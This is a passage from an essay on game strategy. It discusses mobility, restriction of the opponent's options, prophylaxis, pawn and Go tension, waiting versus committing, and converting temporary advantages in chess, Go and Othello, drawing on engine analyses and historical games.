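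Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used a similar idea to study professional games from 1980 to 2026. They placed extra stones at random and measured how far the predicted ownership of different groups and contested areas changed together. Their measure of "tension" is high when one move could affect many groups and areas at once. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. AlphaGo came too late to have started the rise, but may have accelerated it.

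Professionals have also played slightly farther from the edge since 2016 than before. One would expect neither result if they had learned from programs simply to take secure territory and settle the position early. But tension does not measure influence or skill. Beginners' games have the most tension because they are full of unsettled close-range fights.

All of this depends on KataGo's predictions being right. Cerioli and colleagues compared them with estimates from Leela Zero in 50 positions, and the correlation over the empty points was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. However, two programs can make the same mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo. They were much weaker players in general but still beat it, in many games by capturing a large group that KataGo had predicted was safe.

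## Restricting the opponent's options

A player can take the lead in mobility just by taking moves away from the opponent. AlphaZero restricted the movement of enemy kings, and good Othello players limit the opponent's moves until the opponent has to give up a corner. Shannon's formula values every lost move equally, but losing a move does no harm if the player would never have chosen it, which is true of most legal moves.

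### Fewer replies, or the best reply gone

Suppose Black has 30 replies. The best keeps the game level, the second-best leaves Black a pawn behind, and the rest are worse. If Black plays well, White would gain nothing by ruling out the 29 inferior replies but would win a pawn by ruling out only the best one. In general, taking away the best reply gains the difference in value between it and the second-best.

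Barthelemy used Stockfish to measure how much better the best move is than the second best in tournament games. The difference is typically about a tenth of a pawn, so preventing the opponent's best move usually achieves little. Occasionally it is much larger. In the second game of the 2023 world championship match, Ding Liren's best 13th move was 0.77 pawns better than the next best, and he missed both. Across many games, excluding exchanges of pieces, the frequency of a difference Δ falls roughly as Δ^−1.8. If that holds over the whole range, differences of more than a pawn are about a sixth as common as differences of more than a tenth of a pawn.

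A check can remove most replies and still leave a good one. After 1.e4 d6, the normal 2.d4 leaves Black 27 legal replies, while the check 2.Bb5+ leaves five. A program that minimised Black's replies would choose the check, but Black can answer with 2...c6, which blocks the check and attacks the bishop, so White has to use another move to save it.

A player can also be badly restricted while having a normal number of legal moves. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) includes a game in which a program combining a language model with tree search beat Stockfish. The program gave up pawns to paralyse Black's queenside, and by move 16 it was three pawns down. Its 16th move, a4, discouraged ...b5, which would have helped Black bring out its queenside pieces, and prepared to bring a rook into play through a3. Black then had 31 legal moves, including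 ...b5, but the bishop on c8 had none. Two moves later Black gave up a rook for a knight to get some activity, and lost.

It would be better to count only the moves worth considering. Tomašev and colleagues came close to this by using the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gives to each move. Their figures imply about 3.3 workable moves per turn over the 20 plies after 1.e4, compared with 4.4 after 1.Nf3. But a narrow choice does not mean that Black is in trouble, because one good defence is enough, and AlphaZero strongly favours the Berlin Defence against 1.e4.

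### Prophylaxis

Chess players call a move prophylactic if it is meant to prevent the opponent's plan. The term comes from Aron Nimzowitsch, who made prophylaxis a main principle of play in *My System* (1925). According to TheArticle's *Tarrasch versus Nimzowitsch*, his rival Siegbert Tarrasch valued mobility above all and so recommended moves that free a player's own pieces. Nimzowitsch paid more attention to stopping the opponent's freeing moves.

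One of Nimzowitsch's methods was the "mysterious rook move", in which a player puts a rook on a closed file where it seems to have nothing to do. If the opponent then frees their position with a pawn advance, the file opens with the rook already on it, so the advance is still legal but no longer helps. Another method was overprotection, guarding an important point more heavily than seems necessary. *Overprotection, Decoded* explains that this discourages the opponent from attacking the point. According to a review of *My System* on Jeremy Silman's website, the best players already knew most of these techniques, but Nimzowitsch named prophylaxis and overprotection and made them concepts that others could learn.

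The grandmaster Artur Yusupov writes in a foreword to *My System* that two later world champions, Tigran Petrosian and Anatoly Karpov, perfected the prophylactic style. Petrosian sometimes prevented plans long before they were a threat. *How a World Chess Champions' game philosophy could save the World!*, a post on Lichess, describes a rook move he made against a pawn advance that Black might have tried only in the distant future. In Karpov's best-known example, from a 1974 game against Wolfgang Unzicker, he put a bishop on a7, where it blocked the only open file. Black could no longer exchange rooks there, and Karpov had time to line up his rooks behind the bishop.

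Sometimes a prophylactic move needs to stop only one trick. Serper's *The Most Important Concept In Chess* gives an example from a 2026 tournament, where Nodirbek Abdusattorov had a winning position. The natural queen move 58.Qf6 would have let Black force a draw. Abdusattorov saw this and played the quiet 58.Kg1, which kept the win, though a later mistake gave it away.

### A rook move that only holds up a pawn

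Sadler (2021), in *Tigran Petrosian's engine-like wisdom!*, analysed a position in which the best move seems to have been purely prophylactic. Leela Chess Zero, playing White against Stockfish, had more space and more active rooks. Only queens, rooks and pawns were left. Petrosian had written that the main trouble in a cramped position is often the rooks' poor activity, so exchanging a pair of rooks would have helped Black a lot.

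Black's way to do this was ...b5 followed by ...Rc4. If White then captured on c4, Black could recapture with the b-pawn and keep the d-file closed. Without ...b5, Black would have to recapture with the d-pawn, opening the file for White's queen to enter.

Leela played 25.Kb1, and Black played ...b5 a move later. Stockfish's estimate of White's advantage then fell from 1.1 pawns to 0.3. Black soon exchanged a pair of rooks and eventually drew.

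Stockfish's first choice was 25.Rb4. An immediate ...b5 then loses a pawn, because White's queen can go to d3 and attack the king and the pawn at once. In Stockfish's main line, Black cannot play ...b5 until move 30, and by then ...Rc4 would lose. All four rooks stay on the board and White keeps an advantage of about a pawn. White's rook has already moved from b4 to d4, so its main effect on b4 was to delay ...b5.

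Neither 25.Kb1 nor 25.Rb4 takes away any of Black's legal moves. Black has the same replies to both, including ...b5, so counting replies cannot distinguish the two moves.

Sadler does not claim that 25.Rb4 wins. In a test game, the program Stoofvlees played it and beat Stockfish, and a copy of Leela on Sadler's laptop also switched to it after a long search. But in the match, Leela had searched three times as many positions and still played 25.Kb1.

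### Confinement in Go

In Go, a single point can decide whether a large group survives. Suppose White has surrounded a black group with three empty points in a row inside it. If Black plays on the middle point, the group has two eyes and is permanently safe. If White plays there first, Black can make only one eye and the group dies. White's stone takes away just one of Black's perhaps 200 legal moves, but it was the only one that could have saved the group. A Go proverb therefore advises players to play on the opponent's key point.

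A player can also seal a group in by blocking its way to the open part of the board. The group may still live by making two eyes in a small space, but it gains few points and its stones no longer help elsewhere. White seals in the invader this way in the old version of the 3-3 invasion.

Teachers often advise players to attack a weak group to confine it, not necessarily to capture it. Trying to kill the group may require playing stones deep inside its space, and those stones are worth little if the group survives. Stones that confine it from outside can still form a wall or surround territory.

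### When having to move is a burden

In chess, restricting the opponent's moves can win a game because players may not pass. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is to b7. White's king then goes to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen. Black was in zugzwang and would have been safe if passing were legal.

If it is White's turn in the same position, the game is a draw. Moving the king to c6 gives stalemate, and any other move lets Black take the pawn.

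Adding a white pawn on h2 and a black pawn on h4 gives the players one spare pawn move between them, and the result depends on who gets to use it. If it is White's turn, White plays h3, which blocks both pawns, and Black has to make the losing king move. If it is Black's turn, Black blocks the pawns with ...h3, and White can no longer win.

Zugzwang is rare while many pieces are on the board, because a player can nearly always find a harmless move. Many chess programs therefore save time by checking whether a position would still be good enough if the player passed, and if so, they search it no further. Programs usually switch this shortcut off in simple endgames, where it can cause serious errors. Even the basic mate with king and rook against king depends on zugzwang, because at some point the lone king must be forced onto a worse square. Go players can pass, so they do not face this problem.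 Sometimes two opposing groups are so entangled that whichever player attacks first loses their own group, so both players leave them alone.

Stalemate limits how far restriction can go. Suppose Black has only a king on a8, and White has a queen and a distant king. If White puts the queen on b6, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw. A program that only minimised Black's replies would choose this move over any that left Black a reply. White has to leave the black king a legal move until the white king is close enough to help give mate.

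### Games lost by running out of moves

In some games, such as checkers and the Game of the Amazons, a player who cannot move loses. In checkers, losing every piece is just one way of being unable to move. In Amazons, each player has four pieces, called amazons, on a ten-by-ten board. An amazon moves like a chess queen and then shoots an arrow, which also travels like a queen and permanently blocks the square where it lands.

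Mobility is close to the goal in these games, but the number of legal moves can still be misleading, because a player must also be able to move on later turns. Suppose an amazon's only free space is a row of n empty squares beside it. It can move to any of the n squares and then shoot at any of n squares, including the one it just left, so it has n² legal moves. But each turn blocks a square, so it has at most n turns left.

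A player whose two amazons have three empty squares each has 18 legal moves and enough space for six turns. If the opponent's only mobile amazon has a row of five empty squares, the opponent has 25 legal moves but space for only five turns, and loses no matter who starts. The spare pawn move in the chess example was also valuable because it gave the player an extra turn.

### What the evidence is worth

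Most of what chess players believe about restriction comes from games that the winners or their admirers chose and explained afterwards. Of the 109 games in Nimzowitsch's *Chess Praxis* (1930), 29 are on restriction and blockade, and eight are on overprotection and other prophylaxis. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, noted in a 1972 foreword to *My System* that its examples were mostly Nimzowitsch's own games, many against obviously weaker opponents. Nimzowitsch might have beaten those opponents with some other plan.

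Nimzowitsch also made his games fit his system. He admits that Akiba Rubinstein could have refuted his plan in one endgame, which was drawn, yet he calls the game the clearest illustration of the rule behind the plan. Antelacus, in *Prophylaxis and mysterious Rook moves*, checked an endgame against Hermann von Gottschall from the chapter on restraint. Stockfish put Nimzowitsch only about half a pawn ahead, and von Gottschall could have held the position. Chess History's *Nimzowitsch's My System* found that Nimzowitsch's notes to a 1926 game against von Gottschall, and even the recorded moves, differ between a magazine and a later book.

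Prophylaxis is especially hard to judge from game records, because they do not show what would have happened if the opponent had carried out the prevented plan. *Tigran Petrosian Master of Defence*, a collection of Petrosian's games, mentions a related difficulty, that the loser's mistakes are hard to isolate in strategic games. Engine analysis like Sadler's can help, but only one position at a time.

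Press and Golubev (2026) provide broader evidence in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They had language models write yes-or-no rules about chess positions and tested the rules on 200,000 positions from online games. Stockfish rated half of these positions as 1.25 to 2.5 pawns better for the player to move, and half as worse by the same amount. The researchers call the better positions winning, and the table shows how much more often some of the rules held in them than in the worse ones.

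| What is true for the player to move | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Has more material | 56.1 |
| Has more legal moves | 14.7 |
| Has strong forcing moves, while the opponent has none or far fewer | 10.1 |
| Has much more mobile pieces, with material level | 9.0 |
| Opponent has a badly placed knight or bishop | 8.0 |
| Opponent has more pieces tied to defence | 6.6 |
| Opponent's moves more often put the moved piece at risk | 4.8 |

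The rules about restriction have lower figures partly because they describe rarer situations. A rule that holds in 60% of winning positions and 45% of losing ones scores 15. One that holds in 8% and 2% scores only 6, although it is a much stronger sign of an advantage when it holds. The figure for legal moves also includes the effect of having more pieces, and none of these rules isolates the effect of the opponent's number of moves.

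Press and Golubev ran the same procedure on Go positions, with KataGo as the evaluator. Two of the resulting rules detect groups with few liberties, the empty points next to a group, because such groups are in danger of capture. A sealed-in group can have plenty of liberties, so these rules do not measure the value of confinement alone.

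## Delaying commitment and keeping tension

Teachers of chess and Go often advise players to postpone decisions they cannot undo. A knight can retreat from a bad square, but a pawn cannot move backward. In *Elements of Positional Evaluation*, Heisman (2023) counts castling, captures and pawn moves as irreversible. Go stones stay where players put them, so almost every turn is a commitment.

### Two pawns that can capture each other

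Pawn tension in chess occurs when two opposing pawns can capture each other and neither has done so. SparkChess' *Mastering Chess* works through an example from Black's side. White has pawns on c4 and d5, with a bishop behind them on the long diagonal. Black has pawns on c6, d6, e7 and f5. The pawns on c6 and d5 can capture each other. White's d5 pawn also holds back Black's e-pawn, because White could capture the e-pawn whether it moved one square or two.

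| Choice | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| White captures on c6 | Pressure along the d-file, where Black's d-pawn may become weak | The pawn that held back Black's e-pawn |
| White waits | Can still capture later | Lets Black choose first |
| Black captures on d5 | An open c-file | The c-pawn's attack on d5, where White can recapture with a pawn |
| Black advances to c5 | White can no longer capture | Time, because the queenside is now locked |
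| Black waits | Can still capture or advance later | Lets White capture at the best moment and open the bishop's diagonal |

Black's pawn on d6 blocks White's pawn on d5. According to SparkChess, if Black advances a pawn to c5, Black will probably need a knight on c7 and a rook on b8 before playing ...b5 to reopen the queenside. Meanwhile, White prepares e4, which typically leads to a lasting advantage.

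SparkChess reports that waiting is Black's most popular choice at the highest levels, and infers that Black must get enough in return. Popularity is weak evidence, since strong players may share a habit. But the table suggests that players wait because either capture gives the opponent something, so each would rather have the other capture first.

### Openings that leave the centre undecided

In the 1920s, players of the hypermodern school applied similar reasoning to the opening by controlling the centre from a distance with pieces instead of occupying it with pawns straight away. In the Réti Opening, White plays 1.Nf3 and answers 1...d5 with 2.c4. White has not yet put a pawn in the centre, but Black must already decide whether to defend the d-pawn, push it to d4 or capture on c4. In the Grünfeld Defence, Black lets White build a pair of central pawns and then attacks them, at the risk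 that they may turn out to be strong.

Flexible first moves have become more common. McGrath and colleagues found that 1.e4 dominated the earliest recorded games, while 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 gained ground in modern ones. Between 1400 and 1800, White's first moves were about as varied as if players had chosen evenly among 1.3 options, and by the end of the twentieth century that number had risen to 3.7. This may only mean that people gradually discovered alternatives to 1.e4. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, began by giving all 20 first moves equal probability and narrowed them during training to the equivalent of about seven or eight.

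Heisman treats mobility and flexibility as separate elements of a position. Heisman quotes the grandmaster Edmar Mednis, who wrote that modern players want an opening position with "excellent choices of how to proceed". Having such choices depends on how good the options are as well as how many there are.

The blog post *Flexibility* gives an example from Paul Morphy's 1857 game against Alexander Meek. After six moves, Morphy had his knights on d2 and e2 instead of the usual c3 and f3. They got in the way of his queen and bishops, and he had less mobility, with 38 legal moves compared with 42 if the knights had been on the usual squares. But he had kept two important decisions open, because his c- and f-pawns could still move one square to support the centre or two squares to gain space.

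The Hedgehog is a set-up based on waiting. Black puts pawns on a6, b6, d6 and e6, keeps the pieces behind them, and leaves White more space. Black then waits for a good moment to play ...b5 or ...d5, either of which can open the position for Black's pieces. White has to guard against both advances while looking for a way to make progress.

One standard line is 1.c4 c5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nc3 e6 4.g3 b6 5.Bg2 Bb7 6.O-O Be7 7.d4 cxd4 8.Qxd4 d6 9.Rd1 a6 10.b3 Nbd7 11.e4 O-O 12.Qe3 Qc7 13.Bb2. Black now has 37 legal moves, and White would have 48 if it were White's turn. The mobility term in Shannon's formula therefore puts White 1.1 pawns ahead, although strong players have willingly played such positions as Black for decades. The formula has no term for the two pawn advances Black holds in reserve.

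### Possibilities left on a Go board

Go players use the Japanese word aji, literally "taste", for possibilities that remain in a position but that nobody can exploit yet. For example, Black may have trapped a white stone. If White later plays other stones nearby, the trapped stone may help them connect or live. White gains nothing by trying to rescue it now, because Black's replies would remove those possibilities.

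Players call the mistake of removing their own aji "aji keshi". Go Magic's *Aji Keshi* gives the example of an unnecessary peep, a move that threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart. The opponent strengthens them in response, and later attacks no longer work. In the shortened 3-3 invasion, Black avoids this mistake by leaving out an exchange that would strengthen White's wall.

It is hard to know how long to wait. entropi (2011), in *benefit of doubt in removing aji*, asked other players on a Go forum what to do when unsure. Bill Spight replied that a player with only one threat in an area loses little by playing it early, just one ko threat. A ko threat is a forcing move used during a ko, where the rules forbid recapturing a stone immediately and a player must first play elsewhere. Spight said a player with several threats should wait as long as possible before choosing one, because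 the winning move is often one that makes two threats at once. Another player pointed out an exception for moves that force a reply now but may not later.

Professionals also disagree about timing. According to Spight, Sakata was known for playing forcing moves early and Takagawa for playing them late, and both were leading players in twentieth-century Go. Sakata also used to interrupt a sequence to play a probing move elsewhere, then return to the sequence.

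A probing move makes the opponent choose first. Suppose White places a stone inside a corner that Black has loosely surrounded. If Black protects the corner, White can use the stone to help attack from outside. If Black protects the outside, White may be able to live in the corner. Probes can be risky, though, because the opponent may fight back. KataGo Books' analysis of seven-by-seven Go describes a probing cut that Black can resist by escalating, after which most lines become extremely complex fights.

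A player can sometimes wait without losing anything. Two points are miai if either one achieves the same aim, so that a player can answer the opponent's move at one by taking the other. For example, a surrounded group with four empty points in a row is already safe, unlike one with three. If the opponent plays on one of the two middle points, the owner plays on the other and gets two eyes. Playing there earlier would waste a move. According to Go Magic's *Miai*, recognising such pairs helps players avoid committing too much to one area.

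Miai can decide a game. *Miai in a Pro game* (2018) discusses a professional game that a commentator considered over after move 118 because White had two ways to make a large group safe. But even a safe pair of points can have a small drawback. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. The opponent normally cannot cut it because the owner can answer at the other point, but a contributor to Sensei's Library's *Forum for Ko Threat* (2018) notes that playing at one of those points can still serve as a ko threat.

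### When waiting pays

Suppose a player has two plans, whose values A and B depend on something the player does not know yet. Committing now is worth the higher of the two average values. If c is the cost of using a move to wait, q is the chance that both plans will still be available afterwards, and losing them leaves nothing, waiting is better when

q × E[max(A, B)] − c > max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over what might happen.

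For example, a chess player may be planning to attack on the side where the opponent's king will go. Suppose an attack is worth one pawn on the correct side and nothing on the other. If the king is equally likely to go either way, committing now is worth half a pawn on average. Waiting until the king has moved is worth a whole pawn if both plans survive and nothing if they don't. If the waiting move loses 0.2 pawns, waiting is better when the chance of keeping both plans is more than 70%.

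Waiting is therefore most attractive when the opponent has to commit first, the player will learn something useful, and the option will not expire. With miai, q is 1 and c is zero. If the king has already castled, the player in the example has nothing to learn and would only lose time by waiting. A player who could calculate to the end of the game would also have nothing to learn.

The formula overstates the value of waiting if it treats q as a matter of luck, because the opponent also sees the tension and will try to remove an option just when it is about to become valuable.

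This happened in the 2023 world championship game in which Ding Liren missed the two best 13th moves. According to Barthelemy, the best was to capture Ian Nepomniachtchi's pawn on c5 with the d-pawn, which would have kept Ding slightly ahead. The second-best was the quiet 13.b3, which kept the tension but put Ding behind. Ding played 13.e4, which also kept the tension and was slightly worse still. Nepomniachtchi then advanced his c5 pawn to c4, where it attacked a bishop and Ding's d-pawn could no longer capture it, and he went on to win the game.

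Slow moves can also lose to a direct attack. ChessBase's *The Winning Academy 24* gives the example of a 2015 game between Alexander Riazantsev and Daniele Vocaturo. White's c-pawn and Black's d-pawn could capture each other, and White's queen and bishop were aimed at Black's king. Vocaturo, playing Black, left the centre alone and played 9...g6. Riazantsev resolved the tension at once with 10.cxd5 exd5, pushed a pawn to e6 to open lines, and sacrificed his bishop on g6 to expose the king. White soon had a winning position but missed several of the best moves and lost, so the result does not show that Black's slow move was sound.

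### Tension in games by people and programs

Programs keep tension for longer than people do. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. They treated each position as a network. Its links show which pieces attack or defend one another, and which empty squares a piece controls, meaning it could capture an enemy piece that moved there.

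Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these links. It rises as the network becomes more densely connected. Two pawns that can capture each other, with no other links, give a value of 2. Adding one defender for each pawn raises it to 2.4. In an absurd game where both sides always chose a move that maximised tension, the value reached about 10.4 and then stayed roughly constant while neither side made progress.

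Tension peaked higher in grandmasters' games than in the programs' games, but then fell faster. Captures made up 20% of the grandmasters' moves and 13% of the programs'. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the high human peak largely to opening preparation, since players memorise complicated lines and tend to simplify once they have to think for themselves.

Total tension over the first 150 plies also rose steadily with the rating of human players, and was higher when they had more time to think. In games between copies of Stockfish, it rose with search depth, though much less regularly. The benefit of keeping tension may therefore depend on how well a player can calculate, and a player who cannot work out the possible captures may do better to simplify.

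But these correlations do not show that keeping tension makes anyone play better. Turing's laundry objection also applies, because strong players may keep tension as a by-product of making fewer mistakes. Players can also keep a lot of tension for no good reason. Games between players who moved at random had more tension than those of either grandmasters or programs, since random players often leave captures unmade. Even a version of Stockfish that looked only one ply ahead had far less tension than random play.

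Cerioli and colleagues aligned decisive games at the first moment Stockfish put one side more than a pawn ahead. Average tension rose before that moment, peaked shortly afterwards and then declined. So the eventual winner usually gained the advantage while tension was still building, and the players simplified later. This fits the advice to keep tension while the position is unclear and release it once doing so secures an advantage, though the averages don't show which player released it.

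Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, reached a similar result with a different measure, fragility, which adds up the importance of all the pieces under attack. A piece is important if it lies on many of the shortest chains of attacks and defences between other pieces. In 20,685 games, nearly all by leading human players, fragility typically peaked around move 16. The most important piece under attack was a pawn in about 60% of cases, which supports the attention teachers give to pawn tension. After the peak, fragility declined about half as fast in Stockfish's games as in human games.

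Barthelemy also found that Stockfish's evaluations were usually close to level before the peak and much more lopsided afterwards. This is weaker evidence that the peak is a turning point, because evaluations tend to become more lopsided as any game goes on.

Neither study compares keeping the tension with releasing it in the same position. An engine could do this for many positions with pawn tension by scoring the best capture, the best pawn advance and the best move that keeps the tension. Asking strong players to choose among the same moves, with different amounts of time, would then show whether they release tension because it is best or because they cannot calculate what happens if they wait.

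## Turning temporary advantages into lasting ones

A player who keeps the tension hopes for a better moment, but some advantages shrink while the player waits. Chess writers call these advantages dynamic. They include a lead in development (having more pieces in play than the opponent), the initiative (being able to keep making threats) and an exposed enemy king. Static advantages, such as extra material, sound pawns or a won endgame, last until a player does something to remove them.

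Dynamic advantages fade because the opponent can usually repair what caused them, for example by bringing out a bishop or moving the king to safety. Znosko-Borovsky (1938), in *The Middle Game in Chess*, measured a lead in development by counting the moves each side would need to reach its current set-up from the starting position. In a 1913 game between Capablanca and Chajes, Black led 11 to 9 on this count, but ten moves later White led 14 to 12.

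A lead in development cannot grow indefinitely, and every move that fails to increase it lets the opponent catch up. Two or three quiet moves are often enough to erase it. Znosko-Borovsky concluded that a player must turn the lead into some other advantage, and that this is often the moment that decides the game.

An advantage in space lasts longer. When Lasker had more space against Capablanca in 1914, he began by retreating a knight, made four quiet moves before his first threat, and won. His main risk was that Capablanca would break out by giving up a rook for a knight and a pawn, but Capablanca missed the chance.

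### From development to material

Capablanca used a lead in development well in another game from the same tournament, playing Black against Nimzowitsch. Nimzowitsch had won a pawn with his queen, which ended up on a6, but his bishop on c1 and the rook behind it had not moved. Capablanca's pieces were all in play, and his bishop on g7 pointed along the long diagonal at White's knight on c3 and the pawn behind it on b2.

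Capablanca made a threat with almost every move. After 14...Rfe8 15.Qd3 Qe6 16.f3, he had twice made White defend the e4 pawn. His knight then went from f6 through d7 and e5 to c4, where it attacked b2. After 19.Rab1 Ra8 20.a4 Nxd2 21.Qxd2 Qc4 22.Rfd1, White had brought out the remaining pieces, so most of Black's lead in development was gone. But Capablanca had used the time to put his pieces on open lines, where they tied White's pieces to defending the queenside.

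Capablanca could now have won his pawn back by taking the knight on c3, but he played 22...Reb8 because he could get more. After 23.Qe3 Rb4 24.Qg5 Bd4+ 25.Kh1 Rab8, White was about to lose a piece and gave up a rook for the bishop with 26.Rxd4. Two moves later Capablanca also took the b2 pawn. By Shannon's values, White had gone from one pawn ahead to two behind.

Slater described a combination as an exchange of one kind of advantage for another, as when a more mobile player wins a piece by attacking it faster than the opponent can defend it. A player can also give up material for mobility, as AlphaZero does when it sacrifices pawns for active pieces.

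If Capablanca had waited, White would have finished developing and probably won with the extra pawn. Znosko-Borovsky thought Nimzowitsch could still have eased the pressure by giving the pawn back with 22.Nd1.

Reshevsky failed to use an even larger lead against Capablanca at Nottingham in 1936. By Znosko-Borovsky's count he was ahead by 14 moves to 7, but Capablanca, playing White, had no weaknesses to attack. Capablanca exchanged pieces while Reshevsky tried to prepare an attack, and Reshevsky ended up in a lost endgame with an isolated pawn and a poor bishop.

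### Who has to act?

The idea that a player must use an advantage is usually credited to Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world champion. In David Hooper's summary, reprinted in Exeter Chess Club's *The Theory of Steinitz*, an attack from a balanced position fails against correct defence, but a player with a sufficient advantage "must attack or the advantage will be dissipated". Exeter Chess Club's *Lessons from Lasker* quotes a similar line as Steinitz's own. However, Hooper could not find the statement in Steinitz's works. Lasker, the next world champion, attributed it to Steinitz.

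The rule is too strong if it covers every advantage, since a player with an extra pawn and a safe position can often wait without losing the advantage. The trainer Iossif Dorfman gives nearly the opposite rule in *The Method in Chess*. Bajarani and Durarbayli explain in *Game of the Week XXII* that Dorfman asks which side can improve its position whatever the other does. That side is statically better and can play slowly, while the other has to change the course of the game. Znosko-Borovsky had already called the pieces dynamic and the pawns static in 1938, although Bajarani and Durarbayli credit Dorfman with coining both words as chess terms.

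According to energia's *What does Dorfman have to Say on Planning?*, Dorfman judges who is statically better by comparing king safety, material, who would be better without queens, and pawn structure. In one example, material is level and Black's king is stuck in the centre, but Black has the better pawns and would welcome a queen exchange, so White has to attack immediately or will stand worse.

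White should act here under both Steinitz's rule and Dorfman's, because White's advantage is the one that will fade. The rules conflict only if "advantage" means the same thing in both. A player with a temporary advantage has to hurry, even if the position as a whole currently favours them.

Mihai Suba, a Romanian grandmaster, puts more trust in dynamic advantages. In the New in Chess edition of *Dynamic Chess Strategy*, he extends the opening principle of increasing the pieces' potential to all phases of the game. He considers active pieces more important than pawn structure, or even material, when a player's position is bad. This suggests that a player can renew a dynamic advantage with quiet moves and need not exchange it for a lasting one at the first opportunity.

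But Suba also suggests that the point of building up this energy is to direct it at a target at the right time. In a 1982 game against Gyula Sax, he exchanged queens on move 7 and let Black stay a pawn ahead, relying on the initiative. By move 20 Suba was a pawn ahead himself, and Black soon resigned. *dynamize your chess* (Patzer's Review, 2021) notes that Suba does not criticise the principles of Steinitz or Nimzowitsch. He seems to disagree with them mainly about how long a player can keep a dynamic advantage, since he too eventually turned his advantage against Sax into material.

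### How a deadline changes the choice

Suppose a player can take a secure gain worth half a pawn, or use the turn to keep up an attack that has a 40% chance of winning a whole pawn. If there are two turns left and the secure gain will still be available on the second, the player should attack first. This is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 pawns,

because the player can still take the half-pawn if the attack fails. On the last turn, attacking is worth only 0.4 pawns, so the player should take the secure gain. After that, the ability to attack is worth nothing.

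Now suppose the opponent will use the first turn to catch up, so that the secure gain disappears and a second attack has only a 10% chance of success. Attacking first is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 pawns, so the player should take the half-pawn at once, even with two turns left.

An option loses value as the time to use it runs out, and it loses value sooner if the opponent can remove it. Players of real-time strategy games similarly have to choose when to stop expanding their economy and build an army.

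### Exchanging pieces when ahead

A player who has won material usually wants to exchange pieces. Suppose each side has a queen and two rooks, and White also has a knight. By Shannon's values, White's pieces are worth 22 and Black's 19, so White has 16% more. If the players exchange queens and a pair of rooks, White has 8 against 5, or 60% more, and Black has fewer pieces to make threats with. White should normally keep some pawns, though, because a king and knight alone cannot force checkmate.

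Some programmers gave their programs a bonus for exchanging pieces when ahead in material. Stockfish's last hand-written evaluation also encouraged this indirectly, by making a pawn worth about 65% more in the endgame than in the middlegame. If a player was a pawn ahead, exchanging pieces moved the evaluation towards the endgame values and so increased the value of the extra pawn.

In the mobility table, increasing a bishop's mobility from one square to thirteen was worth 0.92 pawns in the middlegame but only 0.59 in the endgame. Giving up that mobility for a pawn would therefore gain 0.08 pawns in the middlegame and 0.41 in the endgame, if nothing else changed. The value of a rook's mobility, however, rose relative to a pawn in the endgame. Active pieces are sometimes a lasting advantage, so a player should check which ones will stay active before exchanging the others.

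Exchanging pieces can also turn a strength into a weakness. In a 1927 game against Alekhine, Capablanca had attacking chances and advanced a pawn to f6, where it seemed to threaten mate. Alekhine exchanged into an endgame in which the pawn was doubled and needed constant protection, and Capablanca lost. Znosko-Borovsky advised players to reassess the position as soon as an endgame seems likely, but not to give up every attack for fear of a distant endgame. He also warned that players who win material often become too passive and let the opponent take the initiative.

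### Why mobility can matter more late in Othello

Clune's termination term gradually shifted the evaluation from mobility to points. Othello programs switch more abruptly. Iago stopped using mobility and its other proxies at about move 46, when it could search to the end of the game and count discs.

But Iago's weight for current mobility kept rising until the switch, and Keyano's also rose during the game. This can be reconciled with the two-turn example by considering when moves are useful in Othello. A player who runs out of safe moves late in the game can lose a corner immediately, while a player who runs short early can still recover. The value of an option can therefore rise as the time to use it approaches, and fall only after that time has passed.

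Mobility still affects the result after the switch at move 46. For example, a player can lose the game by having to pass on move 55. But the program no longer needs to estimate how much mobility is worth, because it can calculate the consequences of having or lacking each move.

### Giving up points in Go

Go programs that maximise their chance of winning treat a half-point win the same as a 50-point win, so when ahead they will give up points to remove even a small risk of losing. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), such programs often choose weaker moves when ahead and win by small margins.

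Not all of these moves make the win safer. *SAI* (2019) points out that when the estimated chance of winning is very high or very low, it no longer distinguishes the best moves from weaker ones. The program may give up a point just because losing it hardly changes the estimate.

Suppose a program is ahead by d points and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d/2)). If it is 10 points ahead, losing one point reduces its chance from 99.3% to 98.9%. If it is one point ahead, the same loss reduces its chance from 62% to 50%. To play for a larger margin, a SAI program that is 10 points ahead can evaluate the position as if it had to give the opponent nine points, so that each further point has a larger effect on its estimated chance of winning.

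The stage of the game matters as well. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) gives the example of a move that loses one point and might reduce the chance of winning by 5% early in the game but by 50% late. Early on, the player has many opportunities to win the point back, while near the end of a close game there may be none.

Rewarding only the expected score would create a different problem, because a small chance of a huge victory could outweigh a near-certain narrow one. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), it is common lore that AlphaGo's training method does not work well with the score as its main target. KataGo therefore adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. Wu gives the total for a game that ends with a lead of x points as

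u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x₀ is the lead the network predicts before it starts searching, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards.

Suppose KataGo predicts a lead of 10 points on a full-sized board and must choose between two moves. The safe move is certain to win by 1 point. The ambitious move wins by 11 if it works and loses by 5 if it fails. With c at 0.4, winning by 1 is worth 0.887, winning by 11 is worth 1.013, and losing by 5 is worth −1.170. The table shows how much risk a program would accept under each kind of reward.

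| What the program maximises | Highest acceptable chance that the ambitious move fails |
|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0% |
| KataGo's combined reward | about 6% |
| Expected score | 62.5% |

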